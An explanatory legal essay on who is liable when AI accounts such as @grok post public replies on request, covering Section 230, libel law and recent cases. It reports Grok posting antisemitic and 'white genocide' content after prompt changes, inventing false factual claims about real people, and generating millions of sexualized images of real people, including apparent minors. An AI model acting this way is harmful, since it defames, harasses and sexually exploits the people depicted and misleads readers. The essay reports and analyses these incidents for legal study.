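# Who Is the Speaker When an AI Account Posts in Public on Request?

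## What happens when an AI account answers in a public thread?

An AI account is a social media account on which a language model writes and publishes posts without a person approving each one. The best-known example is @grok on X (formerly Twitter). Elon Musk's company xAI introduced the Grok chatbot in 2023, and since March 2025 X users have been able to call it into a public thread by typing its handle. The answer appears in the thread under the account's own name. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last week of August 2025, and found that about 62% of such posts get a reply. Perplexity, another AI company, runs a similar account on X. Most other platforms offer their assistants only in private chats.

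Many of these requests are mundane, such as asking for the name of a song or a good place for a picnic. But some replies contain false statements about real people, or sexualized pictures of them, and someone has to be held responsible for the post. That could be the person who asked (the requester), the company that controls the account and its instructions (the operator), the company that trained the model (the developer), the service on which the post appears (the platform), or conceivably the model itself. Courts have only begun to decide which of them is responsible.

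### One reply, step by step

In an invented case, a food bank posts about its winter collection, and a resident of the town writes underneath, "@grok who funds this food bank?" A couple of minutes later the account replies that the money comes from two churches, a supermarket chain and the county, and that the state fined the food bank for fraud in 2023. The list of funders is correct, but the state never fined the food bank. The resident had not asked about fines, nobody at the company that runs the account read the reply before it went up, and some of the food bank's donors are following the thread.

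To trigger an answer, the resident only has to type "@grok" in a post, according to a July 2025 xAI statement reproduced on the website *Groks instructies*. The resident gets no draft to review, so they first see the answer when everyone else does.

The system then collects context. "Who funds this food bank?" does not identify a food bank, so the model also needs the post above it, and sometimes other people's posts from further up. Those posts can influence the answer. In the same statement, xAI blamed some of Grok's worst replies that month on instructions that made the bot match the tone of earlier posts in a thread, even when they contained hate speech. About half of the interactions that Mei and colleagues sampled took place deep in a thread, so people other than the requester had often supplied part of the context.

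The operator adds its standing instructions to this, usually called a system prompt, which the model receives before every request. xAI is one of the few large AI companies to have published its own. TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* quotes a line from the instructions for tagged posts: "You are extremely skeptical." The requester did not write these instructions and may not know they exist.

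Next, the model composes the reply piece by piece from patterns in its training data and whatever the system has retrieved from X or the web. Nothing in that process guarantees that each sentence is accurate. The reply can list the charity's funders correctly and, just as confidently, report a fine that was imposed on a similarly named charity or on no charity at all.

Finally, the account publishes its reply. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) measured a median of 2.68 minutes between request and reply in the spring of 2025. Mei and colleagues could still retrieve 85% of their sampled replies after 48 hours. Where a reply had gone, the request above it had usually gone too. This suggests that requesters, who cannot edit the reply, can often remove it by deleting their request.

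Two failures in 2025 showed how much the account's replies depend on its standing instructions. In May the account began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to questions about almost anything. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the reply bot's prompt on May 14. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that these replies stopped within hours and that many of them were deleted. On July 7 a software update restored a set of discarded instructions. xAI's explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, singled out three lines, including one telling the bot to reply "just like a human" and another telling it not to fear offending people. For about 16 hours, until xAI switched the function off, the account was prone to posting antisemitic material.

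xAI stressed that the July fault was independent of the underlying language model. The developer's product had stayed the same, in other words, while the operator's text around it had changed. Users were not irrelevant either: the instructions made the bot follow the thread, and the threads supplied the hate speech. Outsiders can check only some of this. Willison noticed that the line about not fearing to offend had never appeared in the prompts xAI had published, and the company's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, now under the name SpaceXAI, gives November 18, 2025 as the last update to that collection. The published instructions may well differ from the ones the account runs on.

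### What changes when the answer goes straight into the thread

The resident could have received the same false sentence about the food bank from a chatbot in a private window, and then either left it there or copied it into a post.

| | Private chat | User copies the answer into a post | AI account replies in the thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who composes the words | The model | The model, with any edits by the user | The model |
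| Who reads them before others can | The user | The user | Nobody |
| Who decides to make them public | Nobody does | The user, for this one answer | The operator, in advance for all answers; the requester sets off this one |
| Whose name stands over them | The chatbot's | The user's | The AI account's |
| Who sees them | The user | The user's audience | Anyone who opens the thread |

When a resident copies a model's answer into a post, a person has decided to make it public. The resident has read the sentence about the fine, could have checked it, and chose to post it. This situation is familiar for the platform because, as Villanueva (2026) observes in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*, X is then only carrying material that a user brought to it from elsewhere.

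When an AI account replies in a public thread, nobody reads the reply and then decides whether to publish it. Neither the person who asked in public nor the operator who built an account that publishes whatever the model writes chose the words. Most of the legal difficulty comes from this gap, because the law of publication developed around people who had read what they published, or at least could have. Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, contrasts Grok with Photoshop and with other image generators, which generally leave it to the user to put the result online. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, make the same point about sexualized fakes. Making one used to require a tool, a photograph, a private place to generate the image and a separate channel for spreading it, and each of these took some effort. On X the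 photograph is often already in the thread, and generating the picture also posts it.

An AI account's reply usually has a tiny audience. Half of the replies in Mei and colleagues' sample had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours, while the posts that opened the threads had a median of 39,304. Bobek and colleagues found a median of 44 impressions. A few replies get far more views, which raised the mean in Mei and colleagues' data to 147. Even a small audience can include the wrong people. If forty people read about the fine and ten of them were donors, that would matter a good deal to the food bank.

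### The parties, and four legal words

In the food bank case, the requester is the resident and the injured party is the food bank. The remaining roles can belong to separate companies. Perplexity develops and operates its account but does not own X. In Grok's case, one company holds these roles, and Salvaggio describes xAI as the operator of both Grok and X. xAI, which belongs to Musk's SpaceX, has since changed its name to SpaceXAI and then to SpaceXSI (for SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC), so sources from different months use different names for it.

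In a London lawsuit, each side describes the AI company's role in the way that suits its case. Jess Asato, a Labour member of Parliament, is suing SpaceXSI in the High Court over sexualized images of her that users generated with Grok. Asato says the company built the model, rewrote users' requests to add graphic detail, and published the results from an account it controls, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). In its written defense, dated October 29, 2026, the company argues in part that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts." The case is still at the written pleadings stage.

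Lawyers sort such parties with four words that overlap in everyday use:

- A **speaker** is the one whose statement it is.
- A **publisher** puts a statement before other people and has control over what goes out. In libel law a newspaper that prints a reader's letter can be liable for it just as the reader can.
- A **distributor**, such as a bookshop, passes on finished copies without editing them. Traditionally it is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what was in them.
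- A **host** stores and displays what its users upload.

The legal consequences differ by country. In the United States, Section 230, a 1996 statute, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as a provider of it. In the European Union, a host is exempt from liability for users' content unless it knows the content is illegal and fails to act. X is clearly a host for the resident's question about the food bank. The parties in these cases dispute how the law treats X and the AI company with respect to the answer. In September 2025, the Regional Court of Hamburg in Germany issued an interim order against xAI over a Grok reply.

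### How often people ask for facts, and what they get

People use these accounts to find out what is true, which makes the answer matter more. Estimates of how often they do so vary with the counting method. Bobek and colleagues had a language model assign a single purpose to each of 169,137 request-and-reply pairs from March to May 2025, and it classified 17.8% as requests to verify a claim. Mei and colleagues let an interaction fall into several categories, and classified 21.7% of 41,735 interactions from August to November 2025 as fact-checking.

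In the largest study of accuracy, *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand gathered 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. For 100 of the posts that users asked about, the researchers compared the bots' ratings with those of human fact-checkers. Grok's ratings matched the fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64.0% of the time.

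*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports different numbers from the same research. On 188 posts, Grok agreed with three hired professional fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, and the professionals agreed with one another 59.3% of the time, a gap of only 1.4 percentage points. I would not read either pair of figures as an error rate. When trained fact-checkers disagree on about four posts in ten, many of the posts must be hard to rate, and a bot that disagrees with one of the fact-checkers is not necessarily wrong.

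These researchers also did not measure how often a reply contains a false statement about a named person or organization, which is what the food bank would care about. Versions of Grok that Renault and colleagues reached through the developer's programming interface agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the account on X did. Part of the shortfall therefore seems to come from how the operator deploys the model, which bears on who is responsible.

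Most of Grok's fact-checking replies give readers no specific source to check. Wack and Warren took a 10% random sample of posts from January and February 2026 that asked Grok whether something was true or correct, 47,899 posts in total, and used a language model to code the replies. Only 30.4% named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest gave only a verdict. Bots' fact-checks still persuade people. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that they shifted beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Grok can also make mistakes while false content is spreading widely. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) documented incorrect verdicts in the first days of that war, when an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport drew more than 6.8 million views.

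### The image episode of December 2025 and January 2026

The question of responsibility reached governments after December 29, 2025, when X offered users a feature for altering photographs of real people. Users tagged Grok under women's photographs with requests such as "put her in a bikini" or "remove her clothes," as quoted by LexisNexis, and the account posted the altered pictures in its replies. Axios' *Grok's explicit images reveal AI's legal ambiguities* points out that both the requests and the replies were public. X limited the feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical restrictions on January 14, according to The Independent.

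Several counts of the images circulate, and they measure different things. On January 7, Salvaggio cited a figure of "about 6,700 every hour" from an analysis, without describing the method. That rate comes from the first days, so it is not a reliable estimate for the whole episode.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, estimated the figure of three million from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok's feature produced over 11 days. It sorted the sample with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualized, which scales up to 3,002,712, or roughly 11,400 an hour. The estimate includes about 23,000 images that appeared to show children.

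A sample of that size leaves little room for chance error. The larger doubts concern how the images were sorted and what the total means. CCDH did not examine the original photographs or prompts or determine consent, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes, so it would be wrong to speak of three million nonconsensual images. The New York Times (2026) counted more conservatively, including only images of women over nine days, and found 1.8 million, or at least 41% of the posts. Even the lowest of these numbers is enormous. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on January 15.

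Fontana and colleagues studied how much of this content remained after the restrictions. Between February 19 and March 27, 2026, they collected about two million public Grok conversations, about 50,000 of which contained a Grok-generated image. Around 3% of those involved sexualized depictions of real people made without consent. This figure is not directly comparable to the earlier 65%, because the two studies used different definitions and the later one counted only conversations in which a user explicitly asked for such an image and Grok complied. Most of these conversations targeted one person, usually a woman, and 22.7% of the targets were private individuals.

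During the episode, X blamed the requesters. Its safety team said, in a statement Salvaggio quotes, that X would treat people who got Grok to produce unlawful material as if they had uploaded it themselves. Salvaggio objects that the company was involved in every stage between the prompt and the post: it selects the training data, writes the system prompt, can rewrite the user's request before the model receives it, and can screen the finished image. X was already screening some images, but its system published ones it had marked as unsafe for work behind a warning that readers could dismiss.

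## Does Section 230 protect the company whose AI account posts?

X said it would treat people who requested pictures from Grok as if they had uploaded the pictures themselves. That was a moderation policy, but in an American court the same idea would serve as a legal defense. If the requester is the source of a reply, the company is only carrying someone else's words, and Section 230 generally protects companies that do that.

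Section 230 probably does not protect the company when its model made up the offending sentence, and is more likely to when the account repeats what a person wrote. In January, *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* (Swift, 2026) treated the question of whether a generative model creates content or merely hosts it as still open. Villanueva knew of no clear court rule for replies like Grok's in April, and no court appears to have ruled on an AI account's own posts between then and early December. A suit against xAI by three Tennessee teenagers, who allege that Grok turned photographs of them into sexual abuse material, could test the defense. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) reported that they filed it in a California federal court. Plaintiffs have also sued over AI output for libel (Starbuck v. Google) and product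 liability (St. Clair v. xAI). For now, the best guide is a set of existing rulings about roommates, a heroin sale, background checks and stock scams.

### What the statute covers

Congress passed Section 230 in response to a 1995 libel case, in which a New York court held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's message on one of its financial boards. Prodigy deleted some offensive messages, and the court reasoned that this made it the publisher of the ones it left up. Prodigy received over 60,000 messages a day and said it could not review them all by hand. A competitor, CompuServe, had escaped liability in a similar case because it had no opportunity to review the material before it appeared. The two rulings meant that a service was safer if it moderated nothing.

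Congress removed that penalty the following year with Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code. Subsection (c)(1) bars courts from treating an online service (an "interactive computer service" in the statute) or its users as the "publisher or speaker" of material supplied by "another information content provider." Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the material.

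Federal appeals courts each cover a region, called a circuit, and bind the trial courts within it. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, has decided many of the leading Section 230 cases. The Fourth Circuit covers Virginia and its neighbors. Both courts break the statute into the same questions, which the Fourth Circuit's *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data, L.P* (2022) takes in this order:

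1. Is the defendant a provider or user of an interactive computer service?
2. Does the claim treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information?
3. Did someone else provide that information?

A defendant must meet all three conditions. If the food bank sued for libel over the sentence about the fraud fine, the company could expect to qualify as a provider of an "interactive computer service", because courts read that term broadly. It could also expect a court to find that the claim treats it as a publisher. The Fourth Circuit says a claim does this when it makes a defendant liable for publishing something to other people because of its content, as libel does. The case would therefore depend on who provided the sentence about the fine.

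Other claims can avoid the statute earlier in the analysis. In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), the Ninth Circuit let a product claim over Snapchat's speed filter proceed because the alleged danger did not depend on anything another user had posted. Section 230 also does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, so it would not block a federal prosecution over sexual images of children.

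Section 230 can also protect one company involved in a reply but not another. When Perplexity's account posts a falsehood on X, X is hosting information that another company provided, so it should keep its protection. Perplexity would have a harder time, because it would have to show that the words came from someone else. Grok's operator also owns X. Villanueva thinks this does not automatically defeat the defense but makes it harder to describe the company as a passive host.

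### Who provided the information?

Almost everything online passes through a company's software, so courts need a way to tell when a company has helped to create what it displays. The usual starting point is the Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008). Roommates.com matched people with spare rooms to people looking for one. To join, users had to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and use menus to select their preferences on the same points. The site displayed the answers and used them to filter listings. Two fair housing groups sued, arguing that this was illegal discrimination.

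The court ruled on each of the site's features separately. It denied protection for the compulsory questions, the resulting profiles and the search filter, but granted it for an open box labeled "Additional Comments," even though some users had filled it with blunt racial preferences. The company had written the questions and forced people to answer them, but gave no guidance on what to write in the box.

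Under the resulting material contribution test, a service helps to develop unlawful content, and loses protection for it, by "materially contributing to its alleged unlawfulness." Improving the content generally is not enough. In the court's example, which fits an AI account well, an editor who corrects the spelling of a user's message or trims its length keeps the protection, but loses it by deleting the word "not" from a message saying that someone "did not steal the artwork," because the deletion makes the message libelous.

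Roommates.com also argued that its subscribers published their own profiles, since each of them took the last step before publication. The judges doubted this was true and did not think it mattered. They wrote that a projectionist may press the last button before a film appears, but that does not make the projectionist its sole producer. An AI company that argued the user published the post by typing "@grok" would face the same objection.

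Section 230 did protect the website in the Ninth Circuit's *Kristanalea Dyroff v. the Ultimate Software Group* (2019). Wesley Greer, who was addicted to opioids, asked in a group on the website Experience Project where he could buy heroin. The site later emailed him about a post in the group by another member, who was a dealer. Greer died after buying heroin from him that contained fentanyl. Greer's mother argued that the site had used machine-learning recommendations to steer users toward drug groups and had alerted them to new posts. Greer and the dealer had written the messages that led to the sale, and the court held that the site's features were neutral tools for passing on other people's communications, "not content in and of themselves."

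The Ninth Circuit still follows that reasoning, though with less conviction. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (April 2026), Rohingya plaintiffs argued that Facebook's algorithm had promoted posts inciting violence against them in Myanmar. The panel held that Section 230 barred the claims, but all three judges said their court had read the statute too broadly in earlier cases. Two of them would treat a recommendation as the platform's own message, as the Third Circuit did in *Anderson v. TikTok* in 2024, and they urged a larger panel to reconsider. The third agreed that the court had erred on algorithms but wanted to wait for a case about a more modern, personalized one. The case did not concern generated text, but judges who doubt that the statute covers choosing among other people's posts seem unlikely to apply it to writing new ones.

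*Henderson* comes closest to what a model does with its sources. Public Data collected criminal and other public records and sold access to them. According to the complaint, it replaced the details of criminal charges with its own "internally created summaries." Robert McBride alleged that an employer turned him down after seeing a misleading and incomplete criminal history in a report from the company. Although the records had come from public authorities, the Fourth Circuit held that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Public Data itself provided the misleading information, and it let the inaccuracy claims go ahead.

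The law firm Morrison Foerster concluded in *Fourth Circuit Addresses Whether the CDA Bars Fair Credit Reporting Act Claims* that protection now depends on how a site presents other people's data. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University and a longtime defender of Section 230, was appalled. His 2022 blog post *Fourth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Zeran and Section 230* accuses the court of undoing core parts of its own leading precedent, *Zeran v. America Online*. Villanueva finds *Henderson* more instructive for Grok than the recommendation cases, which is a good comparison because a model also processes other people's records and generates its own account of them. But the Fourth Circuit was applying a credit reporting statute to unproven allegations, and its rulings do not bind courts in California.

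### Two scam-ad rulings on the same day

On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal trial court for Northern California let one lawsuit against Meta continue and dismissed another. Both arose from Facebook ads for "pump-and-dump" schemes, in which fraudsters talk up a cheap stock and then sell their own shares to the people they persuaded.

The plaintiffs in Bouck v. Meta had bought the stock. Law professor Rebecca Tushnet's blog post *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) describes an ad in which a Bank of America strategist appeared to promote a free trading group with "95% accuracy" and daily returns of 30–40%. The plaintiffs alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates additional promotional text, images and video from an advertiser's message.

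Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced this language without the scammers' inspiration, but he wrote that the language "is still the creation of Meta," as quoted in Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. Seeborg relied on Forrest v. Meta, a 2024 ruling from the same court. The plaintiff in that case had also alleged that Meta's tools recombined advertisers' material and used generative AI to optimize it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk*.

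In *Suddeth v. Meta*, plaintiffs whose likenesses the scammers had used without permission argued that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads. Seeborg called this "nothing more than an averment of facilitation" and, citing *Dyroff*, dismissed the case. The *Bouck* complaint involved the same defendant and type of fraud but differed in alleging that Meta's software had written part of the ads.

An AI account's reply looks much more like the ads in *Bouck*. If anything, the company does more to create a reply, because the scammers knew what they wanted to advertise, while the resident who asked about the food bank's funders had no message about a fine for the company to enhance.

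*Bouck* is also relevant because nobody reads these replies before they appear. Seeborg thought that even a cursory look at the ads would have raised suspicion. Meta answered that software had reviewed them, and he replied that a company cannot plead ignorance just because it had a program do the first check. Goldman objects that this skips the difficult question of when a machine "knows" something, and adds that companies now leave a great deal of screening to machines. His objection seems fair, but the exchange between Meta and Seeborg concerned the fraud claim, so it bears on a company's fault and not on whether Section 230 applies.

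This ruling deserves only limited weight because, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out, the judge took the plaintiffs' allegations as true and made no findings of fact, and his decision does not bind other courts. He found a genuine dispute over how much the tools had contributed. The evidence would be enough to "disrobe Meta of Section 230 immunity," a phrase the law firm Finnegan quotes, only if it supported the allegations.

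Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* on June 11, before the evidence came in. The Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 bars most class actions under state law that allege false statements in connection with trading in nationally listed securities. To get around Section 230, the plaintiffs had argued that Meta helped write the false statements. Meta replied that, if so, they were suing over Meta's own false statements, which had led them to buy a stock, and that this made it a securities case. The plaintiffs answered that Meta's statements had not been material to their decision to buy. Seeborg held that the 1998 act barred the suit if the statements were material, and that the claims failed on the merits if they were not. On July 17, another judge of the same court followed his ruling in two similar cases, *Daigneau v. Meta* and *Irving v. Meta*.

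Goldman uses the term "Ninth Circuit switcheroo" for cases in which plaintiffs get past Section 230 with an argument that then defeats their underlying claim. The food bank could avoid this problem because the 1998 act concerns securities, and in a libel case, arguing that the company wrote the sentence helps the plaintiff both get past Section 230 and support the libel claim. The food bank would still have to prove every other element of libel.

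### The dispute over generated text

Section 230 withholds protection from anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the content. The Ninth Circuit made this point in *Roommates.com*, where the users and the site had both helped to create the users' profiles. Companies can argue that a model's reply depends on the resident's question, the thread, the search results and millions of pages of training text, but other people's contributions don't rule out the company's own partial responsibility.

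Goldman's account of *Bouck* frames the issue as whether Meta co-created the ads. Under that framing, the user and the company behind the model would be co-creators of a public reply, which seems a fair description of many replies. This might expose the user to a legal claim, but it does not protect the company. The company needs to show that its own contribution had nothing to do with the unlawful part. That would be difficult in the food bank's case, because the resident only asked a harmless question and the model added the statement about the fine.

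Another argument for protection is that the model is a neutral tool, offered to everyone on the same terms and not designed to defame anyone. Villanueva accepts that X could say this when Grok restates a question or points to other people's reporting. The statute offers some support, because its definition of an interactive computer service includes providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content," and a summary is a kind of digest. But that definition only settles who may invoke Section 230, not whose information is at issue, and a company can be both a service and a content provider. At the 2023 Supreme Court hearing in Gonzalez v. Google, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI that writes poems or polemics goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing or digesting. His remark has no legal force, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

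The answer also depends a good deal on what "neutral" means. In *Dyroff*, the tool was neutral in the sense that users wrote everything harmful and the site passed it along. A model that treats all requesters alike may still write the harmful sentence itself.

A company can also use AI without losing protection. Bloomberg Law's *AI Content Moderation Protected by Platform Shield, Judge Says* (2024) reports on an artist who sued X for suspending his accounts. He argued that Section 230 did not apply because X used generative AI to moderate, but the judge disagreed. Congress meant to protect the removal of users' posts, whatever software does it. In *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, the law firm Crowell & Moring therefore advises its clients to keep hosting content separate from generating it.

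The policy argument for protection is about the cost of lawsuits. Congress wanted to keep the market for online services competitive and free of regulation. In *Roommates.com*, the majority said that judges should resolve close cases in favor of immunity, so that websites do not face "death by ten thousand duck-bites" from lawsuits. Three judges thought the majority had still gone too far against the website, and warned that its decision would chill the development of the internet. An AI account that receives millions of requests a week could face many such lawsuits.

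However, the same majority read the statute as protecting "the removal of user-generated content, not the creation of content." Prodigy could not keep up with messages from other people. The operator of an AI account has the same volume problem, but its own system writes the messages, and it can decide how many to publish and on which subjects. Without Section 230, the company would be in roughly the same position as a newspaper and could still use the ordinary defenses of libel law.

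Opponents of protection usually begin by pointing out that the text is new. Goldman, who does not oppose Section 230, says *Bouck* can be read to mean that the statute does not cover what a model newly creates, as opposed to material it copies word for word from its index or from the user. This rule may be too simple, because *Roommates.com* makes protection depend on what the company contributed to the illegality, and a sentence can be new without adding anything unlawful. For example, if a model accurately paraphrases a newspaper's false report of a fine, the wording is new but the falsehood came from the newspaper.

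Opponents can also cite Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who drafted Section 230 together as members of the House and have both said publicly that it does not protect what generative AI writes. Courts interpret the text Congress enacted and give little weight to what its drafters say decades later. Still, the drafters' view makes it awkward for a company to claim that it is defending the statute's original purpose.

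On balance, the opponents have the better argument about text that a model makes up. Their case is weaker when the model repeats someone else's mistake.

### Three versions of the food bank reply

How this works out for the food bank depends on where the sentence about the fine came from.

Suppose first that the account is **quoting** a neighbor, who wrote further up the thread that the state had fined the food bank for fraud. The account reproduces the post word for word under the neighbor's name. The company has a strong defense, because the neighbor provided the information and choosing which post to show resembles the recommendations in *Dyroff*. The defense would be weaker if the account added "This is correct," because the neighbor did not provide that endorsement. It would also be weaker if the account quoted something its author had never offered for publication, such as a leaked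 private message, because the Ninth Circuit has treated an editor who puts such material online as the one who decided to publish it.

If the account is summarizing, a court would have to compare the summary with its source. If a local newspaper wrongly reported the fine and the account faithfully condensed the article, the company can argue that it contributed nothing to the error. This may be its best Section 230 argument for any text a model has written. No court has tested the argument on an AI account, and a judge who followed *Bouck* closely might decide that the company still created the language.

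If the newspaper instead reported that the state had looked into the food bank and had *not* fined it, the summary reverses the report's meaning, like the editor who deleted the word "not." Much the same is true if the state fined a different charity with a similar name. In that case, every source is accurate and the model creates the error by combining them, which is close to what the plaintiffs alleged about the summaries in *Henderson*. The company would probably lose its protection in both situations.

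If the account is **inventing**, Section 230 should not apply. There is no source to compare with the post, and the company would have to name someone else who provided the statement that the state fined the food bank in 2023. The resident only asked about funding, and nobody whose text went into the training data wrote that sentence about this food bank.

The hardest case is one in which the requester supplies the falsehood, for example by typing "@grok tell everyone this food bank was fined for fraud." The company would compare the requester to the prankster in an earlier Ninth Circuit case who used a dating site's neutral tools to create a fake profile of an actress. The food bank would reply that a dating site does not write the profile, and that the scammers in *Bouck* had also supplied the basic message. If the model made up a year or an amount, the company would have contributed at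 least those details. If it only repeated the accusation, this might be a close case, which *Roommates.com* resolves in favor of immunity.

An outsider often cannot tell which version happened. The food bank sees one sentence in a thread, usually without a link. The company may have records of the posts and pages its system retrieved, but the food bank would normally need a court's help to get them.

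### Defense to liability, or immunity from suit?

In American litigation, that help comes in discovery, when each side has to hand over evidence. So whether a company can use Section 230 to avoid discovery matters almost as much as whether it would eventually win.

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (August 10, 2026) makes discovery harder to avoid. Thousands of plaintiffs, including many states, accuse Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive for young people. The trial judge held that Section 230 barred some claims but let others proceed. Meta appealed immediately, before trial.

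A losing party normally has to wait for the final judgment before it can appeal. Courts make an exception for a small group of rulings that a later appeal could not effectively correct. The digital rights group EFF explains that the exception depends on the type of immunity a defendant has. Immunity from suit is a right not to go through the case at all, so an appeal after the trial would come too late to protect it. Immunity from liability protects the defendant from having to pay, and an appeals court can still enforce that protection after a trial.

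The panel held that Section 230 is only a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit. Meta relied on another part of the statute, which says that "no cause of action may be brought" under inconsistent state law. The judges read those words as an ordinary rule that federal law overrides state law, and pointed to other statutes in which Congress had explicitly granted immunity from suit. They conceded that their court had sometimes called Section 230 an immunity from suit, but said it had used the term loosely and had never decided the point. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

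Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) criticizes the ruling for dismissing those earlier statements. The criticism has merit, because the same court said in *Roommates.com* that in doubtful cases Section 230 should spare websites "costly and protracted legal battles" as well as liability. On the other side, EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, argues that a party able to appeal each ruling separately could prolong a lawsuit indefinitely and make it more expensive.

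A company can still ask the trial judge to dismiss a case under Section 230 at the outset, and if the judge agrees, the case ends there. Under the ruling, if the judge refuses, the company must go through discovery and perhaps a trial before it can appeal, unless the judge permits an early appeal. Meta had asked for permission to appeal early at a previous stage of the litigation, and the judge refused.

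Discovery could require the operator of an AI account to hand over system prompts, retrieval records and internal tests of how often the model invents things. Some companies would rather settle than disclose these, even if they expected to win on appeal. The food bank could also spend years on the case and win at trial, then lose on appeal because the judges decided that someone other than the operator had provided the sentence about the fine.

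## When is a false post by an AI account libel under American law?

If Section 230 does not protect the company, the food bank still has to prove libel, the written form of defamation. Most of what it must prove is easier to show for a public reply than for a private chat. Fault is the hard part, because under American law it depends on how careless or dishonest the publisher was, and nobody at the company read the sentence about the fine before it was posted. As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have held an AI company liable for libel over a model's output. A Georgia court has ruled for OpenAI after reviewing the evidence, and courts in Delaware and Illinois have let cases against Google go forward.

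### The elements in a chat and in a thread

Libel law is mostly state law, within First Amendment limits. *Defamation in the AI Era*, a survey by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, lists what a plaintiff has to show: a false statement of fact about the plaintiff, published to someone else with the required degree of fault, that harmed the plaintiff's reputation.

The claim that the state fined the food bank for fraud in 2023 is a factual one, and public records would show that it is false. Companies sued over AI output argue that readers would not take it as fact, and seldom argue that it is true. In a private chat, the reader has typed the questions, seen the warnings and perhaps watched the model contradict itself, but a donor scrolling through a public thread may see only the answer.

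The thread can also help the company. In *Doe v. xAI*, a proposed class action filed in a California federal court in January 2026, the plaintiff claims that Grok's sexualized pictures defamed her by falsely suggesting that someone had photographed her that way. Anyone who sees "put her in a bikini" directly above such a picture knows that it is fake. The libel claim therefore looks weaker when the picture appears in the thread than when someone has copied it elsewhere, even if it does great harm in both places.

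The statement must also be about the plaintiff, and models sometimes confuse people with similar names. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, according to Quinn Emanuel, a Bing summary described Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, and then, after "However," gave the prison sentence of Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. The court sent the case to arbitration in October 2024, so it may never produce a public ruling. It is usually clearer whom a reply in a thread is about, as in the food bank example, where the food bank's own post is at the top.

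In libel law, publication means that the statement reached at least one person other than the plaintiff. A chatbot's answer to a single user can be enough, but the plaintiff may have trouble proving that anyone else received it, because chats are private and the model may word its answer differently each time. The reply about the food bank was public, so the food bank can take a screenshot showing its date and view count. A small audience affects how much the food bank could recover more than whether it has a claim.

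How much fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials, and later public figures, have had to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the defendant acted out of spite. Private plaintiffs generally have to show only negligence, a lack of reasonable care. A small-town food bank is probably a private plaintiff, though a court might treat a charity at the center of a public controversy as a public figure.

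The last element is damage. Courts sometimes presume that a libel has hurt someone's reputation, but Quinn Emanuel notes that on matters of public concern, even a private plaintiff may need to prove actual malice to get that presumption. Fraud at a charity is very likely a matter of public concern. The food bank would have a much stronger case if a donor who stopped giving could testify that the reply was the reason.

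### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. The ABA Journal reports that the chatbot first answered that it could not open the link he had given it, and produced a summary only after further queries. According to the summary, the complaint accused Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, of embezzling from the foundation while serving as its chief financial officer. Walters had never held that job, and the complaint contained no such accusation. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board and had the real complaint, found within about 90 minutes that the summary was wrong, and he never published it.

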